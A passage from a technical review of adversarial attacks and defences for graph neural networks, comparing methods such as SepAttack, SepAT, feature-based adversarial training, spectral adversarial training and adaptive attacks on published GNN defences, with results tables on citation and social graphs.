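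SepAttack's formula is faster. It attacked one Cora target in 5 milliseconds, compared with 352 milliseconds for Nettack and 154 seconds for IG-Attack. On Citeseer, it was about 35 times as fast as Nettack, half the 70-fold speedup given in the paper's summary.

### Perturbations made for a different model

Mafi and colleagues also computed perturbations on a GCN and applied them to four other models: the graph attention network, GraphSAGE, APPNP and JKNet. APPNP classifies each node from its own features and then spreads the predictions through the graph, while JKNet combines the outputs of all its layers. The transfer ratio is the drop in the other model's accuracy divided by the drop in the GCN's.

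On the two graphs with continuous features, perturbations kept practically their full effect. The ratios for SepAttack were 97.5% to 101.6% on Cora-ML and 99.5% to 103.8% on PubMed, and those for PGD and FGM were also within six points of 100%. On binary features they were lower:

| Graph | Attack | Graph attention network | GraphSAGE | APPNP | JKNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | SepAttack | 50% | 27% | 52% | 73% |
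| Cora | PGD | 79% | 75% | 76% | 92% |
| Cora | FGM | 77% | 70% | 70% | 91% |
| Citeseer | SepAttack | 22% | 31% | 20% | 43% |
| Citeseer | PGD | 66% | 77% | 64% | 88% |
| Citeseer | FGM | 63% | 75% | 57% | 86% |

Mafi and colleagues attribute the pattern to w, arguing that because all the models share the graph and therefore v, transfer depends on whether the models also learn similar feature directions. This is plausible for the binary graphs, where SepAttack relies on one direction from the GCN's weights and transfers worst.

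The near-perfect ratios may have a simpler cause than a shared weakness. If an attack is strong enough to make every model give nearly all PubMed papers the same label, each model's accuracy will be about that class's share of the papers. The ratio is then close to 100% whenever the models' clean accuracies are similar. A test at a smaller budget, with accuracy well above that level, would show whether the models share a weakness.

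The lower ratios matter for testing defences. On Citeseer, the PGD perturbations lowered the GCN's accuracy by 24.1 points but APPNP's by only about 15, although APPNP has no defence. An evaluator who attacked APPNP only with perturbations made for a GCN could mistake the smaller drop for robustness.

### SepAT

Mafi and colleagues also use their formula in place of PGD in adversarial training, in a method named SepAT. Its loss is

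cross-entropy + λ‖W₀‖² + α · mean over labelled nodes of ( ‖f(X + ΔX*) − f(X)‖² + ‖f(X − ΔX*) − f(X)‖² )

where W₀ holds the first layer's weights. The last term penalises any movement of the output away from its clean value, under both signs of the attack. Since w depends on the weights, SepAT updates it at every training step. This takes a single round of an iterative calculation, because w moves only slightly between steps. The perturbed inputs add two forward passes to each update, far fewer than 40 steps of PGD would.

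ΔX* also perturbs the distant nodes that PGD training leaves alone, although the penalty still counts only the effect on labelled nodes.

The budget rises from zero to 10 over the first 50 epochs of training. Without this gradual increase, training was erratic and both clean and robust accuracy were lower. The table gives the results on Kipf and Welling's split of the citation graphs.

| Graph | Clean, ordinary GCN | Clean, SepAT | Under SepAttack, ordinary GCN | Under SepAttack, SepAT |
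|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.7% | 82.2% | 16.0% | 41.3% |
| Citeseer | 69.9% | 68.2% | 15.4% | 33.2% |
| PubMed | 78.1% | 75.9% | 40.6% | 42.6% |

The gains averaged 23.4 points on Cora, 15.1 on Citeseer and 1.6 on PubMed over budgets from 2 to 10. On PubMed, the two-point gain at budget 10 was smaller than the loss in clean accuracy.

Mafi and colleagues label the last two columns worst-case accuracy, but the numbers cover only two perturbations per model, ΔX* and −ΔX*. They acknowledge that they did not test SepAT against adaptive attacks in other directions. They also never attack SepAT with PGD, although they run PGD on ordinary GCNs in the same paper.

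Part of the gain may hold under PGD, because in a linear network σ limits the effect of every perturbation within the budget, so training that lowers σ without lowering the margins protects against all of them. But a real GCN has ReLUs, and on all four citation graphs PGD found more damaging perturbations than the formula did. The 41.3% on Cora is therefore an upper bound on SepAT's worst-case accuracy, and PGD could well lower it.

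At the same nominal budget, SepAttack left an ordinary GCN on Cora with 16.0% accuracy in this experiment but 65.4% in the earlier one. The earlier experiment used more labelled papers, but clean accuracy was almost identical, so the extra labels alone probably don't explain the 49-point gap.

One possible cause is the scale of the features. Kipf and Welling divide each paper's word features by their sum, which reduces the length of the feature vector from 4.4 to 0.23 for a paper with 19 words. An average change of 0.19 is then nearly as large as the whole vector. If the SepAT experiment normalised the features this way and the PGD comparison did not, the attack in the SepAT experiment was about 19 times as strong relative to the data, and SepAT's gain would apply to far larger changes than those in the PGD comparison.

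### Shrinking the weights or evening them out

Mafi and colleagues argue that the simpler defence of penalising σ directly fails, even though the formula's effect is proportional to σ. If training halves W, the attack moves the scores half as far, but every clean margin is also half as large, so the same labels change.

The calculation is correct for a linear network when all weights shrink by the same factor, so a small σ does not prove robustness. But a penalty on σ need not shrink all weights equally. It acts on the direction that W stretches most, while the cross-entropy loss rises when the margins of correctly classified nodes shrink. Training can therefore weaken directions that contribute little to correct predictions and keep the rest.

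The objection would also apply to SepAT. In a linear network, the perturbation given by the formula changes the scores of node i by δvᵢσ, so SepAT's penalty equals σ² times a number that does not depend on the weights. Apart from any effect of the ReLUs, SepAT therefore penalizes σ. Halving all the weights would cut this penalty to a quarter without making any label safer. If SepAT works, a direct penalty on σ might work too, but Mafi and colleagues reject it by argument, without an experiment.

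GCORN's orthonormal weights can improve robustness in cases where scaling all weights down would not. Suppose W stretches one feature direction by 4 and another by 1, and two classes differ by 0.5 in the second direction only. Their scores then differ by 0.5, while an attack of length δ can move the scores by 4δ. Dividing all weights by 4 reduces these to 0.125 and δ, so their ratio stays the same. Orthonormal weights stretch both directions by 1, which keeps the score difference at 0.5 but reduces the attack's effect to δ, so the attacker needs four times the budget to cover the difference.

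The benefit of orthonormal weights depends on which directions separate the classes. If the classes differed by 0.5 in the first direction, the original weights would give a class separation of 2 and a perturbation of 4δ. Orthonormal weights would give 0.5 and δ, which is no improvement because the ratio is the same. Orthonormality therefore helps when a model amplifies the directions an attacker can exploit more than the directions that separate the classes. The rescaling argument does not refute GCORN, but a bound on the weights alone cannot show that the defence works. That depends on how large GCORN's margins remain under the same constraint. An evaluator could test this by running both restarted PGD and SepAttack on the trained GCORN.

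## Training against one attack and testing against others

Mafi and colleagues tested SepAT only under the perturbation it trains on, and Feng and colleagues did the same with GraphAT. To find out whether such a gain holds under a different attack, researchers have to train models against several attacks and test each model under all of them. Three studies from 2019 to 2022 come close to this design. Each uses altered features in training, in testing or in both, but their attackers can also add nodes or change edges, so the results concern more than feature perturbations.

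### Flat in one direction, steep in another

A gain can disappear under a new attack even if the training did exactly what it was meant to do. Suppose a model classifies a paper correctly by a margin of 1, and an attacker can change the input in two directions. Let u be the size of a shift in the neighbours' features and v the influence of newly added links. The ordinary model's margin is

m = 1 − 4u − 4v

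and the budget is √(u² + v²) ≤ 0.5. An attacker who changes only features sets u = 0.5 and lowers the margin to −1. Adversarial training against this attack might produce a model with

m = 1 − u − 4v

The same attack now leaves a margin of 0.5, so the paper keeps its label. But an attack with v = 0.5 still lowers the margin to −1. Training has flattened the loss along u but left it steep along v. Attacks that combine changes along u and v make the trained model mislabel the paper when their direction is more than about 15 degrees from u.

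Training can also make a model less robust to the new attack. Suppose it reduces the model's sensitivity to u but raises its sensitivity to v from 4 to 6. An attack with v = 0.2 then leaves the ordinary model with a margin of 0.2 and the trained one with −0.2. Both models keep the correct label at v = 0.1, so the defence would seem to hold if the evaluator tested only that value.

A model with m = 1 − u − v would resist every attack in the example, because its margin never falls below 0.29 within the budget. The inputs to a real GNN can be perturbed in thousands of directions, and an evaluator seldom knows which of them training has made the model less sensitive to.

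### New nodes with optimised features

*Graph Robustness Benchmark* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) compares attacks and defences on five graphs. In its main experiments, the attacker cannot alter existing nodes but can add new ones, link them to the nodes under attack and choose their features. Each feature can take any value in the range found in the data, which is about −1 to 1 after normalisation on most of the graphs. The test nodes are absent from training. The attacker does not know the model, so all gradient-based attacks compute their gradients on an ordinary GCN.

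The benchmark's FGSM is an iterative attack of 1,000 to 5,000 steps of size 0.01, unlike the single-step version described earlier. Its PGD uses the same number and size of steps but starts from different features. A random attack draws the new nodes' features from a Gaussian distribution. SPEIT, which won a 2020 competition on attacking an academic graph, constructs the new links as well as the features. TDGIA, which several of the same researchers published in 2021, adds nodes in stages around existing nodes whose position in the graph makes them vulnerable, typically those with few links.

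The benchmark uses the FGSM attack for adversarial training. After some ordinary training, each further update begins by adding new nodes to the training graph. The attack adjusts the new nodes' features for ten steps to raise the loss on the training nodes, and the update then changes the weights to lower that loss.

The training attack is much milder than the test attacks. Its ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.1, while the test attacks' thousands of steps can move it across the whole range. The test attacks can also add up to six times as many links per target node on average, because they can use the same number of new links on a group with 10% of the graph's nodes as the training attack can use on the 60% in the training set.

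Zheng and colleagues sort the test nodes into three equal-sized groups by number of links. The next table gives the percentage accuracy of each model with and without adversarial training. TAGCN is a GCN variant that uses separate weights for nodes at different distances. RGCN, which also appeared in the GCORN comparison, is a defence that uses Gaussian hidden vectors.

| Graph and test nodes | Model | Training | No attack | Random | PGD | SPEIT | TDGIA |
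|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMiner, fewest links | Attention network | Ordinary | 59.88 | 57.46 | 58.46 | 57.36 | 42.40 |
| AMiner, fewest links | Attention network | Adversarial | 59.67 | 59.56 | 59.70 | 59.54 | 59.54 |
| Reddit, fewest links | TAGCN | Ordinary | 90.99 | 89.55 | 90.58 | 88.41 | 78.83 |
| Reddit, fewest links | TAGCN | Adversarial | 93.05 | 92.60 | 92.63 | 91.73 | 70.17 |
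| Reddit, fewest links | GraphSAGE | Ordinary | 89.96 | 88.12 | 88.25 | 83.10 | 71.00 |
| Reddit, fewest links | GraphSAGE | Adversarial | 86.86 | 86.71 | 86.77 | 86.65 | 86.29 |
| Flickr, all | GraphSAGE | Ordinary | 50.79 | 49.00 | 43.32 | 43.66 | 50.63 |
| Flickr, all | GraphSAGE | Adversarial | 50.52 | 49.18 | 43.09 | 48.17 | 49.52 |
| Citeseer, all | RGCN | Ordinary | 73.16 | 60.43 | 54.90 | 59.32 | 56.69 |
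| Citeseer, all | RGCN | Adversarial | 75.03 | 72.95 | 73.58 | 71.30 | 71.75 |

The table omits FGSM because its results are almost the same as those for PGD. On the full test sets of AMiner, Reddit and Flickr, results under the two attacks differ by at most 0.15 points for each of the ten models listed. Testing an FGSM-trained model under PGD in this benchmark therefore shows little about its robustness to a different attack.

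### The attention network on AMiner

AMiner is a citation graph of 659,574 papers in 18 classes. On the test papers with the fewest links, two on average, the adversarially trained attention network loses almost no accuracy under any of the attacks, with 59.70% accuracy under PGD and 59.54% under TDGIA.

The ordinary attention network has an accuracy of 58.46% under PGD but only 42.40% under TDGIA. Adversarial training therefore gains 1.2 points under PGD and 17.1 under TDGIA. A large gain was not possible under PGD, which lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by only 1.4 points. Random features lowered it more than PGD did, so PGD's optimised features evidently lost most of their effect when the attacker moved them from the GCN to the attention network.

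The attention network may have learned to ignore the new nodes by giving little weight to neighbours with unusual features. The gain is largest for papers with few links, where a new neighbour can otherwise dominate. For the papers with the most links, 13 on average, the ordinary network scores 75.03% under TDGIA and the trained one scores 75.83%.

Adversarial training did not have this effect on every model. On the same AMiner papers with few links, an adversarially trained TAGCN kept 58.27% under PGD but 49.59% under TDGIA.

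### Opposite verdicts on Reddit

The Reddit graph has 232,965 posts in 41 communities. On the posts with the fewest links, adversarial training helped one model against PGD but not TDGIA, and helped another against TDGIA but not PGD.

Adversarial training raises TAGCN's accuracy under PGD from 90.58% to 92.63%, but it raises accuracy without any attack by the same two points, so the PGD result is not evidence of greater robustness. Under TDGIA, the trained model's accuracy falls to 70.17%, 8.7 points below the ordinary model's. This matches the case in the example where training leaves a model more vulnerable in a direction that the training did not cover.

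Under PGD, adversarial training lowers GraphSAGE's accuracy from 88.25% to 86.77%. Under TDGIA, the adversarially trained model keeps 86.29% accuracy, compared with 71.00% for the ordinary one. Someone who tested only with PGD would have adopted adversarial training for TAGCN and rejected it for GraphSAGE. Both choices would have been wrong if the real attacker used TDGIA on posts with few links.

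The drop in TAGCN's accuracy is limited to those posts. When TDGIA targets all test posts, the adversarially trained TAGCN has an accuracy of 93.12% and the ordinary one 91.77%. The difference may also be partly due to chance. Zheng and colleagues repeated each attack ten times, but the accuracies without an attack have a standard deviation of zero, which suggests that they trained each model only once. Another training run could have produced a TAGCN with different weaknesses.

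Layer normalisation, a defence that does not train against any attack, did better here. It rescales each node's vector to a standard mean and spread, both at the input and between layers. With this defence, TAGCN kept 90.59% accuracy under TDGIA on the posts with few links. But on AMiner's papers with few links, layer normalisation raised the attention network's accuracy under TDGIA only from 42.40% to 43.93%. Like adversarial training, it does not work well in every case.

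### Flickr and Citeseer

On Flickr, a graph of 89,250 images in seven classes, adversarial training with FGSM did not protect GraphSAGE even against FGSM. Over all test images, the adversarially trained model had 43.10% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 43.33% for the ordinary model, and the figures for PGD were nearly identical. On the images with the fewest links, the adversarially trained model did worse, with 44.06% accuracy under FGSM compared with 49.99%. The training attack may have been too weak, since it never moved features by more than 0.1 from their starting values.

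The same training did help against SPEIT on Flickr, by 4.5 points. TDGIA did less damage than PGD on Flickr, although it was by far the stronger attack on AMiner and Reddit. Accuracy on all test nodes, averaged over the ten models listed for each graph, was as follows:

| Graph | No attack | Random | PGD | SPEIT | TDGIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMiner | 66.65 | 65.75 | 65.86 | 64.36 | 60.81 |
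| Reddit | 94.46 | 93.97 | 94.03 | 93.53 | 91.74 |
| Flickr | 49.21 | 48.32 | 46.26 | 45.86 | 48.26 |

No single attack is a safe choice for testing on every graph. A search of thousands of steps did no better than random features on AMiner and Reddit, and neither did TDGIA on Flickr.

The results for RGCN on Citeseer are the best evidence that the gain from adversarial training can carry over from one attack to others. PGD, SPEIT and TDGIA each lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 13 to 19 points, so all three were strong enough to test a defence. Adversarial training raised accuracy by 18.7 points under PGD, 12.0 under SPEIT and 15.1 under TDGIA, and higher clean accuracy can explain only 1.9 points of each gain. The test set has about 950 papers, so each accuracy has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, far less than these gains.

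Zheng and colleagues write that training with FGSM shows "great generality" against other attacks. The results for Citeseer and for the attention network on AMiner support this, but those for TAGCN on Reddit and GraphSAGE on Flickr contradict it. The published tables also overrepresent successful defences, because they list only the ten best-ranked models for each graph. The adversarially trained attention network ranks first on AMiner but is missing from Flickr's list, where the ordinary attention network ranks seventh. Either adversarial training made the network worse on Flickr, or the benchmark did not include the trained version there.

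### Feature training against edge attacks

Two other studies tested whether training on altered features protects a model against altered edges, and their results differ. Wang, Liu and Hsieh (2019), in *GraphDefense*, found that it protects almost as well as training on altered edges. They used GraphSAGE on Reddit and split the posts into 65% for training, 11% for validation and 24% for testing.

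The training procedure first uses an ordinary model to predict a label for every node. It then repeatedly picks a random group of nodes, computes a perturbation that raises the loss on that group and retrains the model on the result. The loss uses both true and predicted labels, so the training also covers unlabeled nodes. One version perturbs the node features, and the other, GraphDefense, perturbs the adjacency matrix. GraphDefense may give edges fractional or negative weights, which no real attacker could do.

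At test time, the attacker changes a set number of edges to cause errors on a group of 128 posts. The table gives accuracy in per cent for different numbers of changed edges.

| Training | No attack | 50 edges | 100 edges | 150 edges | 200 edges | 300 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2 | 80.0 | 69.5 | 56.9 | 47.8 | 35.3 |
| On feature changes | 86.4 | 84.1 | 82.8 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 68.0 |
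| On edge changes | 91.9 | 83.9 | 80.2 | 78.3 | 76.3 | 69.7 |

After 300 changes, feature training kept 68.0% accuracy and edge training 69.7%, about twice the accuracy of ordinary training. All the accuracies are multiples of 1/640, so they probably come from five groups of 128 posts. The sampling error is then about 1.8 points, so the two methods are too close to rank under attack. Without an attack, feature training lowers accuracy by 7.8 points and edge training by 2.3. The advantage of feature training is speed, because the gradient for a batch of features takes less time to compute than the gradient for all possible edges.

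On Cora, feature training achieved about a third of GraphDefense's accuracy gain, compared with 95% on Reddit. When Wang and colleagues attacked groups of 100 papers with 100 edge changes, a GCN kept 40.8% accuracy with ordinary training, about 51% with feature training and 69.2% with GraphDefense. They suggest that the type of data matters, because Reddit has continuous features and Cora has binary ones. But the two tests also use different models and different shares of labelled nodes, so they do not show whether the type of data caused the difference.

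### When a feature change can imitate an edge change

Wang and colleagues support their result with an argument about a linear two-layer GCN, whose scores are Â²XW. Suppose an attacker changes the edges so that Â becomes Â + E. A feature change ΔX has the same effect on the scores if

Â²(X + ΔX) = (Â + E)²X

and this equation has the solution

ΔX = Â⁻²(Â + E)²X − X

They conclude that feature perturbations include every small edge perturbation, so a model trained to resist the former should also resist the latter.

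The solution exists only if Â is invertible, and for some graphs it isn't. Suppose Ana and Ben are friends with each other and with nobody else. Every entry of Â for this pair is then ½, so the GCN gives both accounts the same scores whatever their features are. If an attacker removes the friendship, each account's scores depend only on its own features, so the two can receive different labels, which no feature change could achieve while they were linked.

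Even where the solution exists, it may be far too large for the training budget. Consider a model that averages a node's features with those of its neighbours. If a node has d links, counting the self-link, and the attacker adds k neighbours whose features differ from the old average by g, the average moves by

k g / (d + k)

On Reddit, 300 changes to a group of 128 posts come to 2.3 per post, and the average post has about 100 links. If all the changes add links, they move the average by only about 2% of g. The true share is probably higher, because the attack works on GraphSAGE's shorter, sampled lists of neighbours. With 25 sampled neighbours, it would be 8%. On Cora, the attack makes one change per paper and the average paper has four links, so one new neighbour moves the average by about 17% of g. Small feature changes are therefore a better substitute for the edge attack on Reddit than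 for the one on Cora.

### A model that resists PGD and fails under Nettack

Li, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Spectral Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Network*, attacked 1,000 papers one at a time by changing their links. The attacker could make as many changes as the target had links, an average of four on Cora. Adding four neighbours to a paper with four links would move its average by 44% of g.

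They computed two attacks on an ordinary GCN: Xu and colleagues' PGD on edges, and Nettack restricted to edges. One of the tested models was trained on PGD edge changes, with ten steps per update and a budget of 5% of the edges. Three others were trained on feature changes. BVAT (batch virtual adversarial training) and Feng and colleagues' GraphVAT perturb the input features, while LAT (latent adversarial training) perturbs the first hidden layer. The table gives accuracy under attack in per cent.

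| Model | Cora, Nettack | Cora, PGD | Citeseer, Nettack | Citeseer, PGD | PubMed, Nettack | PubMed, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCN | 5.3 | 7.0 | 6.3 | 7.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Trained on PGD edge changes | 10.1 | 45.2 | 11.0 | 53.5 | 8.6 | 62.3 |
| BVAT | 12.3 | 23.6 | 10.9 | 28.3 | 9.6 | 15.7 |
| GraphVAT | 10.4 | 20.7 | 10.7 | 30.3 | 9.3 | 16.3 |
| LAT | 6.7 | 18.8 | 6.0 | 25.4 | 4.4 | 14.7 |
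| Low-rank graph only | 66.5 | 56.1 | 65.1 | 61.4 | 77.0 | 69.6 |
| Spectral adversarial training | 69.5 | 69.6 | 67.1 | 67.0 | 82.0 | 75.8 |

Training on PGD edge changes raised accuracy on Cora by 38.2 points under PGD but only 4.8 under Nettack. Both attacks could make the same number of changes, and they left the ordinary GCN with almost the same accuracy, so the trained model must have learned to resist the particular edges that PGD tends to choose. Since Nettack's changes also lie within the budget, the model's worst-case accuracy is at most 10.1%, less than a quarter of the 45.2% measured under PGD.

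Feature training raised accuracy under Nettack by at most seven points on any of these graphs. Under PGD, it raised accuracy on the Cora targets from 7.0% to 23.6% at best. Li and colleagues conclude that feature training is insufficient against edge attacks because it perturbs each node separately and ignores the links between nodes. The size of the perturbations may matter just as much. Li and colleagues tuned the scale of the feature changes between 0.01 and 0.1, whereas an attack that doubles a paper's neighbourhood can shift its average features by almost half the distance to another class.

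### Why the two studies disagree

*GraphDefense* found a large benefit from feature training on Reddit, while *Spectral Adversarial Training* found a small one on citation graphs. Much of this difference probably comes from how much each attack changes the target's neighbourhood. The Reddit attack alters a small part of each post's neighbourhood, so training on modest feature changes covers shifts of about the same size. The attack on Cora can replace the target's original neighbours or add enough new ones to outnumber them. In the two-direction example, this larger change corresponds to a much larger v, and a model that is only a little less steep along v will still fail.

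The strength of the attack also affects how much a defence appears to help. After 300 edge changes on Reddit, the ordinary model still had 35% accuracy, and feature training had easier cases to correct. In the citation graphs, the attacker could concentrate on one target at a time and reduced the ordinary GCN's accuracy to between 3% and 8%. If that attack was several times stronger than it needed to be, a defence could double every paper's margin and still show almost no gain.

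The data and the labels differ too. Reddit's features are continuous, so a small shift in them resembles the effect of averaging in a new neighbour, whereas on Cora a new neighbour adds whole words. The Reddit model had labels for 65% of the posts, but the models of Li and colleagues had labels for only 10% of the papers, so training on labelled nodes left many neighbourhoods unperturbed.

These differences do not fully explain the results. On Cora, feature training achieved 36% of the gain from edge training in *GraphDefense*. The figure was 43% in *Spectral Adversarial Training*, using BVAT under PGD, although the attack was much larger. The two studies used different training methods, and neither varied the budget, the type of features and the share of labels separately. Doing so on a single graph could show which matters most.

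### Perturbing the spectrum

Li and colleagues propose a method that splits Â into its eigenvectors, which are patterns over the whole graph, and their eigenvalues, which give each pattern's weight. The method keeps only the patterns with the largest eigenvalues, 30 on Cora and Citeseer and 150 on PubMed. During training, it changes the eigenvectors and eigenvalues, rather than particular edges or features, by one gradient step each, of length 0.1, and trains the model to predict correctly despite these changes.

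The resulting model keeps about 70% accuracy on Cora under both Nettack and PGD, so its gain carries over between these two attacks. But most of the benefit comes from discarding patterns. A GCN with the reduced graph and no adversarial training keeps 66.5% under Nettack and 56.1% under PGD. Adversarial training adds 3.0 points under Nettack and 13.5 under PGD, and it also restores much of the clean accuracy lost through the reduction.

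The reduction works because changes to a few edges mostly affect the patterns with small eigenvalues, which the model no longer uses. But the attacker computed these changes on an ordinary GCN, which uses all the patterns. An adaptive attack could target the patterns that remain. Agreement between Nettack and PGD is weaker evidence here than it seems, because two attacks on the same surrogate can both miss the same weakness.

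### Altered text and altered links

Lei, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning*, compared many defences under changes to text and to edges. They did not pair training attacks with different test attacks, but their results show the same pattern for defences built into a model's design. The ten graphs, whose nodes each have a text, covered papers, web pages, social media and products. The models included ordinary GNNs, robust GNNs and language models that read the text of a node and its neighbours.

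In the evasion tests, one attack changed 20% of the edges, and the other replaced the text of 40% of the test nodes with text generated by a language model. Both attacks were deliberately strong. Lei and colleagues found that under weak attacks, the ranking of defences mostly reflects their clean accuracy, as also happened with TAGCN under PGD on Reddit. They did not use gradient-based attacks on text because these transferred poorly between models.

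GNNGuard, a defence that filters out neighbours with dissimilar features, was among the best GNNs under edge changes but did badly when the text changed. RUNG, a newer defence that makes the aggregation of neighbours more robust, followed the same pattern. The GCN and the attention network were weak against edge changes but held up well against text changes.

GNNGuard's reversal probably occurs because its neighbour filter makes the model less sensitive to edge changes but more sensitive to text changes. When an attacker links a paper to an unrelated one, GNNGuard discards the link because the papers' features differ. When the attacker instead rewrites the paper's own text, the paper no longer resembles its genuine neighbours, and GNNGuard can discard them too. Suppose a paper has four neighbours and a one-layer model gives all five texts equal weight. The altered text makes up a fifth of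 the average, so the neighbours' texts can outweigh it. If the filter removes all four neighbours, the model has only the altered text left to use.

The choice of text features also affects the ranking. Earlier tests of GNNGuard mostly used word counts. With features from the language model RoBERTa, GNNGuard came close to the best results under edge changes, presumably because these features make it easier to tell related texts from unrelated ones. The tested defences also include GCORN and NoisyGCN, which gives both at least one independent comparison, though the discussion of the rankings focuses on other models.

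Even on the same kind of data, the ranking also differed between evasion attacks, which happen at test time, and poisoning attacks, which alter the training data. A language model that Lei and colleagues fine-tuned on each node's text and its neighbours withstood edge changes at test time better than most robust GNNs. When the attacker replaced the text of 80% of the training nodes, the same model's accuracy on Citeseer fell by 25%, while most GNNs lost 5% to 10%.

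They also propose SFT-auto, a language model that learns both to predict labels and to detect altered input. In their tests, it was strong against both kinds of attack. The results for adversarial training on Reddit and Cora are a reason to also test it against alterations it has not learned to detect.

How much harm either attack can do depends on the graph. On PubMed, where the text alone predicts the class well, models rely less on links and are harmed less when the links change. Links carry more of the information in Computer and Photo, two graphs of products that customers buy, and changing those links does more harm.

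## Attacks fitted to the defence and test settings that change the result

Li and colleagues tested their low-rank defence with perturbations computed on an ordinary GCN, so the attacks could not exploit weaknesses specific to the defended model. An adaptive attack uses full knowledge of the defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues designed adaptive attacks for seven popular defences and found that most of the defences were little better than an undefended GCN, or worse.

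### Seven defences

"Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?" sorts 49 published defences by method and tests seven, usually the most cited of each kind, which were chosen before any experiments were run. All seven are designed to resist changed edges, and the main tests change only edges.

| Defence | How it resists changed edges | How the attack gets around it |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Removes edges between nodes with few features in common | Considers only edges that pass the filter |
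| SVD-GCN | Keeps only the strongest patterns in the adjacency matrix | Favours edges that survive this step |
| ProGNN | Learns a cleaner adjacency matrix during training | Uses several trained copies, restarts and a start from another model's attack |
| GNNGuard | Gives dissimilar neighbours less weight or none | Lifts the cut-off while computing gradients |
| GRAND | Trains on randomly masked features | Fixes the random choices and starts from an attack on ProGNN |
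| RGCN | Uses Gaussian hidden vectors | Needs only a direct gradient attack |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Favours neighbours close to the median | Changes the distance calculation so that every possible edge has a gradient |

The attack on SVD-GCN was the most destructive. Like the defence by Li and colleagues, SVD-GCN keeps only the strongest patterns, which filters out much of what Nettack adds. Gradients through the filter are unstable, so during the search Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced it with an estimate of how much of each edge change remains after filtering. For each node i, Pᵢᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the retained patterns represent the node. The attack multiplies the effect of an edge between i and j by ½(Pᵢᵢ + Pⱼⱼ). An edge keeps 80% of its effect if its nodes have values of 0.9 and 0.7, but only 10% if they have values of 0.15 and 0.05.

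The attack on SVD-GCN uses its budget on edges that get through the model's filter, mostly those connecting to nodes that already have many edges. On Cora-ML, changing 2% of the edges reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to below 24%. The defence by Li and colleagues may have the same weakness.

Designing a first working attack took about three days for SVD-GCN and half an hour for Jaccard-GCN.

### How much of the gain remained

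Mujkanovic and colleagues ran the tests on Cora-ML and Citeseer, using five data splits of each, and measured accuracy over a range of attack budgets. For global attacks, a model's score is the area between its accuracy curve and the accuracy of a network that ignores all edges. They stop measuring where the two meet, because beyond that budget a user would be better off discarding the graph. For attacks on single nodes, the score is the whole area under the curve.

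Adaptive attacks lowered the defences' robustness scores by 40% on average compared with perturbations transferred from a GCN, and the drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. For example, if a score falls by 40%, from 0.50 to 0.30, the estimate based on transferred perturbations was two thirds too high.

Under global attacks, almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN with well-tuned settings. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC still beat the GCN in some tests, but by less than their developers had reported. Even these gains may be overstated. Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that several research groups have developed attacks specifically for the GCN, so its measured robustness is probably closer to its true worst case than the defences' measured robustness is to theirs.

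They also applied the perturbations made for each model to all the others. In 15 of 16 cases, the attack designed for a model did the most damage to it. They published the altered graphs as a quick first test for new defences. A defence that loses its advantage on any of these graphs is not robust, but one that passes still needs to be tested against an adaptive attack designed for it. SVD-GCN would have partly passed if the collection had excluded the graphs made for it.

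### What a fair feature test needs

Few of the surveyed defences deal with altered features. Of the seven tested, only SVD-GCN does so deliberately, by applying its low-rank approximation to the feature matrix as well. Its developers had tested it only against Nettack's mixture of edge and feature changes, most of which are to edges. Mujkanovic and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that SVD-GCN was not much more robust than a GCN even against feature changes chosen without regard to the defence, so they saw little point in designing an adaptive attack.

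They recommend testing any new defence against feature changes with adaptive attacks, using an attack budget that suits the data. Limiting the size of the change often works for continuous features, but other kinds may need more complicated rules. They left joint attacks on edges and features to future work, partly because it is unclear how many changed words should count as one changed edge.

A feature test also needs a different baseline from an edge test, because a network that ignores edges is immune to edge attacks but fully exposed to feature attacks. Mujkanovic and colleagues suggest label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the edges and does not use the features. If label propagation classifies 70% of papers correctly, a GNN that falls to 60% under a feature attack is worse than a method that ignores the features. This baseline would not work on PPI if the evaluator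 withholds all labels in the test graphs, because there would be no labels to spread.

### Starting from another model's attack

Meta-PGD is a poisoning attack that computes gradients through the whole training process. In the edge experiments, it sometimes failed to converge when it started from zero change. Mujkanovic and colleagues solved this by starting from a perturbation that already worked against another model. The choice of model mattered against GRAND, where a perturbation from an attack on ProGNN worked well as a starting point but one from an attack on an ordinary GCN did not.

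The same remedy should help with feature attacks. To test GCORN, for example, an evaluator could start one PGD run from the ΔX that did the most damage to an ordinary GCN. If the evaluator keeps the most damaging perturbation from any step, this run does at least as much damage as transferring that ΔX unchanged. Such starts are a useful addition to random ones, which rarely activate units that depend on many features at once.

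### Memorised answers in transductive tests

Mujkanovic and colleagues left out adversarial training, partly because its gains against edge changes seemed to come from self-training. Gosch and colleagues confirmed this for Xu and colleagues' training method. Self-training first trains an ordinary model on the labelled nodes and uses it to predict labels for the rest. A new model then trains on all the nodes, treating the predicted labels as correct. In a transductive test, these nodes include the test nodes, so the new model learns the predictions made on the clean graph, which the attacker will later try to change.

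When PGD changed up to 10% of the edges on Cora, most of the GCN's gain came from self-training. Adding adversarial training to self-training helped only slightly, and adversarial training alone could reduce accuracy under attack.

Gosch and colleagues then trained a model that had almost perfect robustness. They used GPRGNN, a GNN that computes

softmax( γ₀H + γ₁ÂH + … + γ_K Â^K H )

where H holds scores based on each node's own features. Training can adjust the weights γ, which determine how much nodes at each distance count. If γ₀ is 1 and the others are 0, the edges have no effect. After self-training combined with training against an attacker who could change as many edges as the graph contains, GPRGNN's accuracy on Cora stayed almost constant under severe edge attacks. It had memorised which label belonged to which paper's features.

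This shortcut fails when the attacker changes the features. The trivial defence described earlier still works, because the model always uses its stored copy of the clean graph, so neither altered words nor altered edges affect it.

A trained GNN does not store such a copy, though it may memorise some of the clean-graph answers. GraphAT and the robust training of Zügner and Günnemann use unlabelled test papers during training, so some of their gains may not extend to new papers. The certificates remain valid for the papers they cover.

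### Training without the test nodes

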